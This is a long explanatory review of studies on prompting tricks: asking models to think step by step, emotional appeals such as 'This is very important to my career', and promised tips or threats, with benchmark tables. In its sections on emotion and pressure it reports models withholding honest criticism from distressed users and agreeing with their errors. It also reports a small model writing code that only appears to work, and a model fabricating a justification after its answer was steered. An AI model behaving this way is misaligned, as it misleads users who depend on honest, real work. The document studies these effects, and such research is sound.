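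Published results may be selective, so the researchers also tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while questions about common sense or reading comprehension showed little or no gain. Scores also rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, but up to 95% of that gain came from questions where either the question or the reply contained an equals sign, which suggests that it too came mostly from math.

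Sprague and colleagues tested 182 combinations of model and dataset in the three softer categories (knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning). After a strict correction for multiple tests, 59 of them showed a significant gain, including 26 on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Scores on StrategyQA also improved for 10 of the 14 models. Its questions are designed to need several steps, so it is one of the few non-mathematical benchmarks where one would expect a gain.

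Sprague and colleagues then looked at which part of the reasoning produces the gain. They had models translate each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program, and compared three ways of getting from the plan to an answer. Models got only part of the gain when they answered directly from the plan, and most of it when they worked through the plan in writing. Having a computer run the plan usually worked best. This fits the pen example, where it is easy to see that one must multiply, subtract and divide, but hard to do so without writing anything down. Sprague and colleagues also cite theoretical results that written steps fundamentally extend what a network of this type can compute.

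In June 2025 Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, the Wharton researchers who had tested courtesy, published *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They tested eight models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 25 times under each prompt. Among models without reasoning training, the largest average gain from asking for step-by-step reasoning instead of a direct answer was about 13.5 percentage points. But when only questions answered correctly on every run counted, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell by 17.2 points. Written reasoning can vary between runs, so a model may sometimes miss a few questions it used to get right every time, even while its average improves. Reasoning models' scores changed by only about 3 points in either direction, and their replies took 20 to 80% longer.

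### What the phrase is compared with

In all these studies, the main comparison is with a model that could not, or was told not to, write anything before its answer. Kojima and colleagues gave it no room to work through the problem. Sprague and colleagues used instructions such as "immediately generate the answer" and checked that the answer came early. These baselines are sensible for testing whether reasoning helps, but hardly anyone uses a chatbot that way. A user deciding whether to add the phrase would otherwise just ask the question, without restricting how the model replies.

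Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested both baselines on recent models. They switched off each model's built-in thinking mode as far as the settings allowed, ran it once per question at temperature zero, and varied the instruction. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba:

| Benchmark | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning" | No instruction | "Think step by step" |
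|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.4 | 93.4 | 94.2 |
| MATH | 66.1 | 72.3 | 72.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.8 | 69.1 | 68.6 |
| MMLU | 80.6 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
| StrategyQA | 72.1 | 71.3 | 75.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 89.7 | 89.4 | 89.1 |

On GSM8K the phrase beats the direct answer by 49.8 points. That gain has two parts:

$$94.2-44.4=\underbrace{(93.4-44.4)}_{49.0}+\underbrace{(94.2-93.4)}_{0.8}$$

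Lifting the ban on reasoning added 49.0 points, and the phrase added another 0.8, or about 11 of the 1,319 questions. If answers changed as often as in the invented test described earlier, the margin of error would be about 1.7 points, so the phrase may have had no effect.

This is because models already reason without being asked. Lei and colleagues had another model judge whether each reply contained a step of inference before the answer. Across all six models, 99.7% of replies to the maths problems contained one, with thinking switched off and no further instruction.

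The model that scored 93.4% may have had little room to improve, but Qwen3-235B, a larger relative, had plenty and didn't improve either. It scored 75.9% on MATH without an instruction and 74.9% with the phrase.

Telling a model to answer directly lowered its scores when it complied. GPT-5.4 lost 22.7 points on GSM8K and 28.5 on MATH, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 25.1 and 16.9. Qwen3-235B lost nothing on GSM8K, but only because it hardly ever followed the instruction, and 0.5% of its replies contained the answer alone. A test with a "direct answer" baseline therefore has to check whether the model gave only the answer.

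Gemini 3 Flash's results are harder to explain. It never gave an answer alone, even when told to, yet that instruction raised its score by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 22.0 on MMLU-Pro. Lei and colleagues asked for final answers in a box, and across their prompts about 13% of Gemini's replies had no box that a program could read, compared with almost none of GPT-5.4's. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better formatting rather than better maths.

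In another condition, Lei and colleagues nearly recreated the 2022 baseline. They started each model's reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box, then scored whatever it put in the box first. Average accuracy on the maths problems fell from 83.8% to 32.8% across four models. Some of that loss came from empty or unreadable boxes, particularly with DeepSeek. Still, models that normally solve most of these problems do very badly when they have to start with the answer, as text-davinci-002 did. Written reasoning still has the advantage that Kojima and colleagues found, but current models get most of it by default.

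The change was gradual. Pushkin and colleagues tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K, giving them either the bare problem or the problem with "Let's think step by step" at the start of the reply:

| Model | Bare problem (% right) | With the phrase (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B (trained for maths) | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 |

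The phrase raised Llama's score by 14.1 points even compared with an unrestricted reply. Llama was the model that opened with "16 liters", and a model that tends to state its answer first has a lot to gain from starting with the working. Pushkin and colleagues expect free replies eventually to beat the phrase, but in their tests the phrase still did better with all three models. Their data also show that the older method of giving worked examples had become harmful for some models. Mathstral scored at most 74.2% with examples from the benchmark's training set, nearly 10 points below its score on the bare problem.

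The phrase can still be useful when a question takes several steps but the model tends to answer immediately, as it may with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. In Lei and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B answered every StrategyQA question with a plain yes or no unless told otherwise, and "Think step by step" raised its accuracy by 4.4 points. A smaller model from the same family gained 5.4 points and a larger one gained 3.5. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test covered only one model family and 687 questions, but all three models improved.

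*QuantumBench*, by Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025), is another counter-example. It has 769 university questions on quantum science, each with eight options, and three-quarters of them require algebra. The phrase helped three non-reasoning models most, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-chat and Qwen3-Max, but it also made their replies more expensive. Questions that need a long derivation but only a single letter as the answer are probably close to the ideal case for the phrase.

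### When written reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning takes time and tokens, and on some tasks it also lowers accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, adding the phrase lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. Kojima and colleagues found that the model's reasoning was often sensible but sometimes ended with several options instead of one. On BoolQ, where a short passage contains the answer, Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 87.3% when Lei and colleagues added the phrase.

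*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows how much the effect of written reasoning depends on the task and the model. With reasoning, Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, rose from 65.4% to 89.6% on logic puzzles, while the even smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B fell from 77.6% to 67.2% at spotting anachronisms. On questions about social situations, four of the five models did worse with reasoning, by at most 1.4 points.

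The same research suggests that reasoning is less useful on some of these tasks because the model's answer may be more or less fixed before it writes anything. In one experiment, the researchers shifted the model's internal activity towards "yes" while it was writing about a sports question. The answer flipped, and the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to justify the new answer. In the pen problem, by contrast, the model needs the written working to find the answer.

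*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, reports a much larger drop, citing work by Liu and colleagues on tasks from cognitive psychology. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored up to 36.3% lower on these tasks than GPT-4o did when answering without reasoning. Because these are different models, the gap can't be attributed entirely to reasoning. According to the guide, models without reasoning training also did worse when prompted to reason, though the drop was smaller.

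Prompting a model to reason is also a poor substitute for training it to reason. In one comparison in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did worse when told to plan each reply before writing it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to think before replying easily beat the prompted model.

### Advice for reasoning models

Many current services let users choose how much a model reasons. According to *Exstill* (2026), the strongest open models now reason by default. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have low, high and maximum reasoning settings and default to the maximum. GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity and the tools it needs.

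Even so, some developers have recommended the old phrase for their reasoning models. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) added "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within" a box to every maths question, following the official guidelines for DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ. The box makes the answer easy for a program to find, but the recommendation doesn't establish that asking for steps improves accuracy. Testing that would require keeping the request for a box and dropping the request for steps.

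A newer version of the advice is to tell the model to "think hard". *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* recommends this because services that set thinking time automatically sometimes stop too early. Its example is a counting task that ChatGPT-5 got right in a new conversation after thinking for about 400 seconds. The phrase might plausibly help on a service that routes requests, since wording could affect which model answers, but one success is only anecdotal evidence.

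If a service has a reasoning effort setting, raising it is a more dependable way to get more reasoning than adding a phrase to the prompt. Lei and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to think step by step with its reasoning effort set to none, and it still mostly gave bare answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

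## Emotional appeals

Users who add "This is very important to my career" to a prompt are telling the model that the answer matters to them, not giving it an instruction like "Let's think step by step." A person might take more care after hearing this, and many users believe that a model will too.

*Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made the sentence famous and introduced EmotionPrompt, a method that adds emotional sentences to ordinary prompts. The paper reported relative gains of 8% on one group of tasks and 115% on another. Its main table shows how both figures arose and supports a much more modest claim.

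### The eleven additions

Li and colleagues drew on psychological research into how encouragement and other people's opinions affect human performance. They wrote eleven short additions and put them at the end of the prompt, one at a time. Six of them:

| Addition | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| "This is very important to my career." | High stakes |
| "You'd better be sure." | Mild pressure |
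| "Take pride in your work and give it your best." | Encouragement |
| "Are you sure that's your final answer? It might be worth taking another look." | A request to check |
| A request for a confidence score between 0 and 1 | A new item in the reply |
| A combination that asks for a confidence score and the main reasons, and calls the task vital to the user's career | Stakes and two new items in the reply |

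They tested the additions on 45 tasks with six models, ranging from Flan-T5-Large, which is tiny by current standards, to GPT-4. Of the tasks, 24 came from Instruction Induction and were mostly simple exercises, such as giving the first letter of a word, forming a plural or adding two numbers. The other 21 came from BIG-Bench and were much harder. In one, the model has to decide whether a series of directions leads back to the starting point.

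Several of the additions are hardly emotional. Asking the model to check its answer or give reasons changes the task, which might explain any improvement. The combined addition, which asks for reasons, did best on BIG-Bench. It asks for the answer first, and reasons written after an answer can't help the model find it, but some models may have written the reasons first. A prompt that asked for a confidence score and reasons without mentioning a career would have separated the effect of those requests from that of the emotional wording.

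The plain career sentence, the most famous emotional appeal, did best on Instruction Induction but poorly on BIG-Bench, so the best evidence for it comes largely from tasks few people would need help with.

### How the gains reached 8% and 115%

Li and colleagues started from two kinds of prompt, some human-written and some from APE, a method that has a language model write the prompts. On Instruction Induction they also tested versions with five solved examples. These are the averages over the six models:

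| Tasks and starting prompt | Without addition | Mean of the eleven | Best of the eleven | Relative gain of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human-written | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 | 7.0% |
| Instruction Induction, machine-written | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 | 7.4% |
| Instruction Induction, human-written, with examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 | 9.2% |
| Instruction Induction, machine-written, with examples | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 | 8.4% |
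| BIG-Bench, human-written | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 17.3% |
| BIG-Bench, machine-written | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 212.6% |

The Instruction Induction scores are percentages of correct answers. On the BIG-Bench scale, 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to human experts.

The mean of the first four relative gains is 8.00%. The mean of the last two is the famous figure:

$$\frac{17.3\%+212.6\%}{2}\approx 115\%$$

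Most of the 115% thus comes from the machine-written prompts, which were very bad. GPT-4 scored 22.69 on BIG-Bench with the human-written prompts and 6.70 with the machine-written ones. The machine-written prompts averaged 2.39 without an emotional addition and 7.47 with the best one, so a rise of about 5 points more than tripled their average. The human-written prompts scored higher than 7.47 with no addition, so rewriting a machine-written prompt would have helped more than adding an emotional appeal.

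All six gains are also for the best of the eleven additions, which Li and colleagues picked after seeing the scores, so the winner's curse applies here too. If eleven useless sentences produced scores that varied around the baseline with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would still score about 1.6 points above the baseline on average.

A user who adds an emotional sentence without testing eleven of them first should expect something closer to the mean. For human-written prompts without examples, the mean gain on Instruction Induction was 0.33 points, and the models disagreed about its direction:

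| Model | Without addition | Mean of the eleven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 44.91 | 50.56 | +5.65 |
| Llama 2 | 33.46 | 35.95 | +2.49 |
| ChatGPT | 75.20 | 76.85 | +1.65 |
| GPT-4 | 80.75 | 78.96 | −1.79 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 25.25 | 22.93 | −2.32 |
| BLOOM | 50.33 | 46.61 | −3.72 |

GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, lost accuracy on average and gained only 0.85 points with its best emotional appeal, although Li and colleagues suggest that larger models may benefit more. They attribute small gains like this to high baseline accuracy, which may be right for GPT-4 but can't explain BLOOM's small gain, since BLOOM got only half of the answers right without an appeal.

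The results with solved examples are better evidence for the method. The mean score of the eleven additions was higher than the plain human-written prompt's score for all six models, by 0.1 to 4.1 points. A real effect of a point or two on these models is quite possible, but it's hard to be more definite because the table gives no margins of error and the experiment didn't test an unemotional sentence of similar length for comparison.

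Li and colleagues also looked for a mechanism by calculating how strongly each word in the prompt influenced the output of Flan-T5-Large, the model with the smallest gain. Positive words such as "success" and "confidence" had a large influence. This shows that the words affected the output, but not that they improved it.

### Truthful answers that say nothing

The same paper reports that emotional additions improved truthfulness by 19% and informativeness by 12% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Two specially trained models marked each answer, one for whether it was true and the other for whether it contained information. On average over the eleven additions, the results were:

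| Model | True, plain prompt (%) | True, with additions (%) | Informative, plain prompt (%) | Informative, with additions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 75 | 80 | 53 | 68 |
| Vicuna-13B | 77 | 82 | 32 | 5 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 54 | 54 | 42 | 38 |

ChatGPT's answers became more truthful and more informative. Vicuna's became slightly more truthful but gave almost no information. When the prompt asked "Are you sure that's your final answer?" and suggested taking another look, Vicuna's answers were 100% truthful and 0% informative. A reply like "I have no comment" gets the same scores because it contains nothing false and gives no information.

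The 19% and 12% gains are in percentage points and can be reproduced by picking the best addition separately for each model and each measure. Asking ChatGPT for a confidence score produced its highest rate of informative answers (94%) but lowered its truthfulness from 75% to 61%. Other additions produced its highest truthfulness (87%), so no single addition produced both improvements.

### What human raters preferred

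Short tasks with fixed answers leave out much of what people use chatbots for. Li and colleagues also asked 106 people, about 90% of them students aged 20 to 25, to judge longer replies. GPT-4 answered each of 30 questions twice, once with a plain prompt and once with an emotional one. Ten questions came from TruthfulQA, fifteen invited biased answers, and five were requests for poems or summaries. The raters scored every reply from 1 to 5 for overall quality, truthfulness and responsibility.

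Across the three measures, the emotional versions scored 10.9% higher on average. They scored lower on only two of the 30 questions, and on nearly a third of them overall quality rose by about a point or more. A multiple-choice test couldn't have detected these gains, because it doesn't measure how full an explanation is or how good a poem is. Later null results on accuracy therefore don't refute the human ratings.

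There was only one pair of replies for each of the 30 questions, so the 106 raters' scores show fairly well what people thought of those pairs, but not whether GPT-4 would write a better reply next time. Li and colleagues also note that the scores varied a great deal between raters.

The published replies suggest another explanation for the preference. When asked whether blind people cope very poorly with daily life, GPT-4 gave a confidence score of 0.95 and four numbered reasons under the emotional prompt, both of which were requested in the combined addition. When asked whether women should handle garbage sorting, it wrote that such challenges can "provide growth", which echoes an addition that calls challenges "opportunities for growth". Raters may well have given that reply extra marks for responsibility, since the top of that scale was for replies likely to have a good influence on society.

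Some longer replies were no better. In a comparison of Western and Chinese culture, the reply to the emotional prompt described Western culture, then repeated that description after "On the other hand". In one of the two cases that Li and colleagues count as failures, the reply to the emotional prompt used words like "completely" and "will not" where the reply to the plain prompt used "generally" and "may even be". They suspect that "You'd better be sure" and the mention of a career made the model sound more certain.

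Readers may have preferred the fuller replies. But if they did so because of the numbered reasons, users can ask for reasons without mentioning their careers.

*Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* also scored the quality of open-ended replies, using a rubric that included accuracy, depth, coherence and creativity. Neutral prompts generally gave the most reliable results, while supportive and threatening ones made quality more variable, and the effects differed between models. These findings are at odds with the human ratings but don't flatly contradict them, because a prompt can raise average quality and still make individual replies less predictable.

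### Later tests of accuracy

Tests on newer models have mostly gone back to questions with fixed answers, and they find very small effects.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, began each question with a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. GPT-4o wrote the sentences to suit the question, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" Unlike most of the EmotionPrompt additions, these describe the user's feelings rather than encourage the model. The researchers tested three models at temperature zero on six benchmarks covering maths, medicine, reading, common sense, social situations and a mixture of hard reasoning tasks.

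Most changes were close to zero. Zhao and colleagues give full figures for GSM8K, the school maths problems, where they also included a fourth model, GPT-OSS:

| Model | No emotion (% right) | Lowest of the six emotions | Highest of the six emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.97 | 94.62 (surprise) | 95.42 (sadness) |
| GPT-OSS | 94.67 | 92.87 (anger) | 94.90 (happiness) |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.00 | 94.62 (anger) | 95.12 (happiness) |
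| Qwen3 | 93.93 | 93.74 (surprise) | 94.15 (happiness) |

Of the 24 combinations of model and emotion, 10 scored above the baseline, 13 scored below it and one matched it. Happiness scored above the baseline with all four models, but only by two or three questions out of about 1,300. The models already got about 95% of the questions right, so scores could rise by at most about 5 percentage points.

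Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the problem made little difference. Paraphrasing the problem itself lowered accuracy by as much as 7.8 points. That drop may have little to do with emotion, because a paraphrase can make a maths problem less clear or lose a detail. This is a good reason to distrust experiments that rewrite whole questions in an emotional tone.

Zhao and colleagues used medical exam questions to test two other possible explanations for the small effects. The emotions might have been too weak, so they compared "I am afraid" with "very afraid" and "extremely afraid", and did the same for the other five emotions. Accuracy barely changed. GPT-4o's sentences might also have been unnatural, so four graduate students wrote their own. Qwen3-14B scored about the same with both kinds, but only 219 questions had usable answers, too few to detect a difference of a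 point or two.

The exception was SocialIQA, a set of questions about what people in everyday situations feel, want or will do next. Results there varied more, but no emotion was consistently best, and the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. A model could easily read a sentence like "I am absolutely furious about this situation!" as part of the story, which may change what the question appears to be about.

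Even if no emotion helps on average, different emotions might help with different questions. To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained a small program, EmotionRL, to choose one of the six emotions for each question. The program learned from records of which emotions led to correct answers on training questions, then chose emotions for new questions, which avoids the winner's curse. On all five benchmarks in this test, it did at least as well as the average of the six fixed emotions and gave modest gains over using no emotion.

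This suggests that the effect of an added sentence is partly predictable from the question, but it is weaker evidence that emotion matters. A program would beat the average of the six emotions just by learning to avoid the worst one. A more informative test would compare EmotionRL with the single emotion that worked best in training, or with a program that chose among six unemotional sentences in the same way. A user can't apply the method by hand, because nobody knows in advance which emotion suits a given question.

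Johi and colleagues compared two theories, one that praise makes a model more eager to agree and therefore less accurate, and the other that threats reduce accuracy, much as stress does in people. Previous work had reported effects of 2 to 5 points for each. Joshi and colleagues ran 12,000 trials of each kind of wording, at three levels of intensity, and found practically no difference in accuracy between praise and threats. Neither theory predicts this result, unless praise and threats happen to reduce accuracy equally.

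Prompts with praise or pressure did slightly worse than neutral prompts, but this difference is less certain, partly because only 4,000 trials used neutral wording. Still, users of the five 2026 models tested have no reason to expect more correct answers on reasoning questions after adding praise or pressure.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that a larger test does not support the earlier claim of 8 to 115% gains. They say the claim rested on 13 to 20 items, but the appendix of the EmotionPrompt paper by Li and colleagues lists 100 test cases for most tasks. Joshi and colleagues also used different models and wording, so their results can't show that Vicuna or ChatGPT gained nothing in 2023. The stronger objection to the old figures is how Li and colleagues calculated them. Vaugrante and colleagues separately tried to replicate EmotionPrompt and also failed.

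### Emotional users get less criticism

Emotional wording has a much larger effect when a user asks for a judgment that has no fixed answer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to favour replies that please the user over honest ones. It used 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

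Seven models first commented on each post as a story about somebody else, five times with differently worded instructions, and the majority verdict counted. Each model then received the same post as a message from the user. GPT-4.1 labeled every reply by whether it implied that the poster had acted wrongly. On a sample of 140 replies from the whole study, its labels agreed well with those of human experts.

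Models often dropped their criticism when the poster was the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 27.7% of the posts it had criticized, GPT-5 for 40.6% and Llama 3.3 for 46.3%. The reverse change was rare. Some of the difference may come from the instructions. The models were asked to comment on the story but received the user's message without any request, and a model that isn't asked to judge may reasonably not do so.

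The test of emotion avoids this problem, since it compares users' messages with other users' messages. A line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service gives its model, stated that the user had recently been feeling a certain way. The share of withheld criticism then rose further, by these averages across the seven models:

| User's stated feeling | Increase in withheld criticism, in percentage points |
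|---|---|
| Loneliness | 12.9 |
| Distress | 10.3 |
| Joy | 7.8 |

Joy had the smallest effect of the seven feelings tested, but it still had one, so unhappiness can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps any personal detail makes a model gentler. An unemotional detail, such as the user having recently moved house, would be a useful control.

Models also differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld 17 to 25 points more criticism, depending on the feeling. Claude changed little when the system prompt mentioned the user's distress, but it withheld 16 points more when users mentioned it themselves in an earlier message.

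In a test with 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, the models hardly ever switched from disagreement to agreement. They more often stopped taking a position, for example by moving to a broader and safer subject. GPT-4o did this 63 percentage points more often with angry users, but that figure is based on the roughly 38 posts it had originally disagreed with.

So an emotional appeal can hurt a user who wants frank feedback. Leaving one's feelings out and presenting the text or dispute as somebody else's probably works better. The study covered personal conflicts and opinions, so the results might differ for drafts or business plans.

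Emotional statements can also affect factual answers, at least in models trained to sound caring. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to write warmer replies and compared them with the originals on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rate was about 7.4 percentage points higher. Adding a statement of the user's emotions to each question widened the gap to 8.9 points. In a separate analysis of specific feelings, sadness had the largest effect, widening the gap from 6.8 to 11.9 points.

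The researchers also added statements about how much was at stake, which come closest to "This is very important to my career". With these, the gap stayed at 7.4 points. High stakes may still affect accuracy, because a statement that helped or hurt both versions equally would leave the gap the same. But the result suggests that sadness and importance work differently. The EmotionPrompt additions include statements of importance but none that express sadness.

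The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's mistake, such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's London." When questions included false beliefs like this, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. Simply instructing two of the original models to be warm had similar but weaker and less consistent effects. Someone who asks a chatbot to be a supportive friend may therefore get slightly less accurate answers.

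Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, found hints that cheerful prompts make replies more agreeable. They tested joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity on GPT-4o mini. Accuracy hardly changed. The largest gain, from 91% to 93%, came from encouragement written by people. To measure agreeableness, they had the model compare its replies with and without the emotional wording and pick the more positive one. Feedback on poems was more positive in 61% of comparisons when GPT-4o mini had written the encouragement, but in only 39% when people had written it. They ran no significance tests and acknowledge that using one model to write prompts, answer them and judge the answers could bias the results. More positive replies are also not necessarily less honest.

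Pressure might also encourage shortcuts when a task is impossible, such as writing code that only appears to work instead of saying that the instructions contradict each other. In 160 conversations, a researcher gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model, four such tasks and followed up in eight different tones. Signs of shortcuts were most common under pressure, appearing in 11 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters, and picking the worst of eight tones probably exaggerates it. The model was explicitly honest about the problem more often with a calm tone, but still in only 7 of 20 runs.

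## Offers of tips and threats of punishment

An emotional appeal tells a model that the answer matters to the user. Tips and threats add consequences for the model itself, such as $200 for a perfect reply or deletion for a wrong one. The user can't carry out either, because a chatbot can't receive money and a user of a commercial service can't delete the model.

### The first test measured length

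The tipping belief grew out of a joke. In late November 2023, Theia Vogel joked on X that ChatGPT wanted a tip for checking some code, and another user asked whether paying would improve its work. Vogel posted a test on December 1. The basic prompt asked for the code of a simple image-recognition network. Vogel added one of three sentences and averaged the length of five replies. Mauran, in *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'*, an article for the news site Mashable, reported these results:

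| Added sentence | Change in average length |
|---|---|
| "I won't tip, by the way" | −2% |
| "I'm going to tip $20 for a perfect solution!" | +6% |
| "I'm going to tip $200 for a perfect solution!" | +11% |

With five replies per prompt, chance could easily produce gaps of this size. If the length of single replies had a standard deviation of 15% (an invented figure), the difference between two averages of five would have a standard error of about 9.5%. The order of the results is slightly better evidence. If the added sentences had no effect, there would be a 1 in 24 chance that the four averages rose in order from refusing to tip, through the baseline, to the largest tip. Selective posting of striking results weakens this evidence too.

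The test's wording was also flawed, because both sentences offering a tip included the phrase "perfect solution" and the one refusing a tip did not. "Give me a perfect solution", with no mention of money, would have been a useful control.

The main limitation of Vogel's test is that it measured only length. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses*, Vogel found that the longer replies contained more detail, and that ChatGPT never mentioned the tip unless asked about it, in which case it declined the money. Nobody had checked whether the replies were more accurate, despite the headline. Mauran offered a $200 tip with a question about the best films of 2023 and got two top-ten lists instead of one, which is better only if the user wanted a second list.

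### How an empty promise could change a reply

A model can't learn from being paid or cheated, because a conversation doesn't change its parameters, so the promise can only work as text.

Vogel told Mashable that a model with only pretraining would probably react to a tip, because offers of money may accompany longer answers in places such as bitcoin forums. Even a slight reaction could lengthen replies noticeably. If a model has a 20% chance of ending its reply after each paragraph, its replies will average 1/0.20 = 5 paragraphs. If a tip lowers that chance to 18%, the average rises to 1/0.18 ≈ 5.6 paragraphs, an 11% increase, even though the model has no additional information.

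The extra text could still help. A longer reply may include a function that a program needs, or working that leads to the right answer to a maths problem. It won't help with a question of fact if the model hasn't learned the answer.

There is also reason to expect tips to have no effect. Vogel had thought that training on people's judgments of replies would erase the association between payment and thorough answers. People judging replies presumably prefer a thorough answer whether or not the request mentions payment, so this training should teach the model to be thorough either way.

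### Ratings by people

Later that December, *Principled Instructions Are All You Need for Questioning LLaMA-1/2, GPT-3.5/4* (Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen, 2023) recommended 26 prompting principles. Principle 6 is to add "I'm going to tip $xxx for a better solution!" and principle 10 is to include "You will be penalized".

Bsharat and colleagues tested each principle on 20 questions. Models answered every question once with the original prompt and once with the principle applied, and people compared the two replies for quality. The researchers tested correctness on a separate set of harder questions. For GPT-4, they reported average improvements of 57.7% in quality and 36.4% in accuracy across the principles. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses* reported a 45% improvement from offering a tip, a figure it took from one of the paper's charts.

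If the 45% is the share of questions on which the reply improved, it means 9 questions out of 20. With so few questions, the true share could be from about 26% to 66%. The figure also lacks a clear baseline, because two replies to the same prompt differ by chance and a rater will often find one of them better. Giving raters pairs of replies to the unmodified prompt would have shown how often that happens.

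Some of the modified prompts changed more than the phrase under test. The paper's opening illustration combines the tip with a request for a simple explanation, so it can't show the effect of the tip alone. In describing their method, Bsharat and colleagues also don't mention hiding from raters which reply came from the modified prompt. They report that all 26 principles generally brought significant improvements, including ones as different as repeating a word and writing "You MUST". All of them may work, but a comparison that favoured any modified prompt would give the same result.

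The paper acknowledges that it used a limited selection of questions and that other raters might judge differently. Its results are consistent with people preferring replies to prompts that offer a tip, but they are weak evidence that the offer caused the preference.

### Tests with checkable answers

A much larger test began on the day of Vogel's post. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) gave four models 11,000 questions from 11 tasks. Most required a label, such as whether a film review was positive or a tweet was sarcastic. The researchers set the temperature to zero and added to the prompt either a promise to tip "for a perfect response" or the sentence "I won't tip by the way."

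| Added sentence | Llama 2 7B (% right) | Llama 2 13B (% right) | Llama 2 70B (% right) | ChatGPT (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| Refusal to tip | 35.3 | 55.2 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| $1 tip | 52.0 | 57.9 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| $10 tip | 52.6 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| $100 tip | 50.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 78.2 |
| $1,000 tip | 47.8 | 52.0 | 56.9 | 78.1 |

The smallest model gained up to 10.8 points, far too much to be chance across 11,000 questions. Its score also shifted easily with other prompt changes, rising 7.6 points when the researchers turned the question into a command. Some of the gain may come from better formatting, since the researchers counted unreadable answers separately and these can't score as correct.

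Tips barely changed ChatGPT's score. Each one lowered it by 0.3 to 0.5 points, while adding a single space to the end of the prompt lowered it by 0.2. Every tip also lowered the score of the largest Llama model, and the promise of $1,000 lowered it by 8.1 points.

Salinas and Morstatter suggest that larger models are less sensitive to irrelevant words. ChatGPT's results fit this, but a large tip hurt the 70B model more than the 13B model. The suggestion also seems to conflict with Bsharat and colleagues' finding that larger models benefit more from their prompting principles, although that finding covered many kinds of advice besides tips.

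These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model works harder for more money. The three Llama models all did worse with $1,000 than with $10, and ChatGPT's score barely moved. ChatGPT also gave similar individual answers whether the prompt promised a tip or refused one, so mentioning a tip may have mattered more than promising one. But the test doesn't show whether tips improve essays or programs. If a tip works by making replies longer, it would help little on this test, where the whole answer is "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic".

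Paul Gauthier, who develops the programming tool Aider, wanted to stop GPT-4 Turbo from replacing code with comments such as "…include original method body…". Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark of 89 tasks in which the model had to move a function elsewhere in a large file. A program checked that the new function was about as long as the old one, so a reply that left out code would fail.

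Gauthier combined several popular appeals, telling the model that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatised by truncated code. The appeals lowered the model's score with both Aider's existing format for edits and a new one. Switching to the new format alone raised the score from 20% to 61% and cut the number of tasks with lazy comments from 12 to 4.

This result is evidence against the combined appeals on the kind of task where a longer reply should help. It doesn't isolate the tip's effect, and the tip might have helped a little while the other claims did harm. Aider also gives no exact scores for the appeals, so the drop may have been small.

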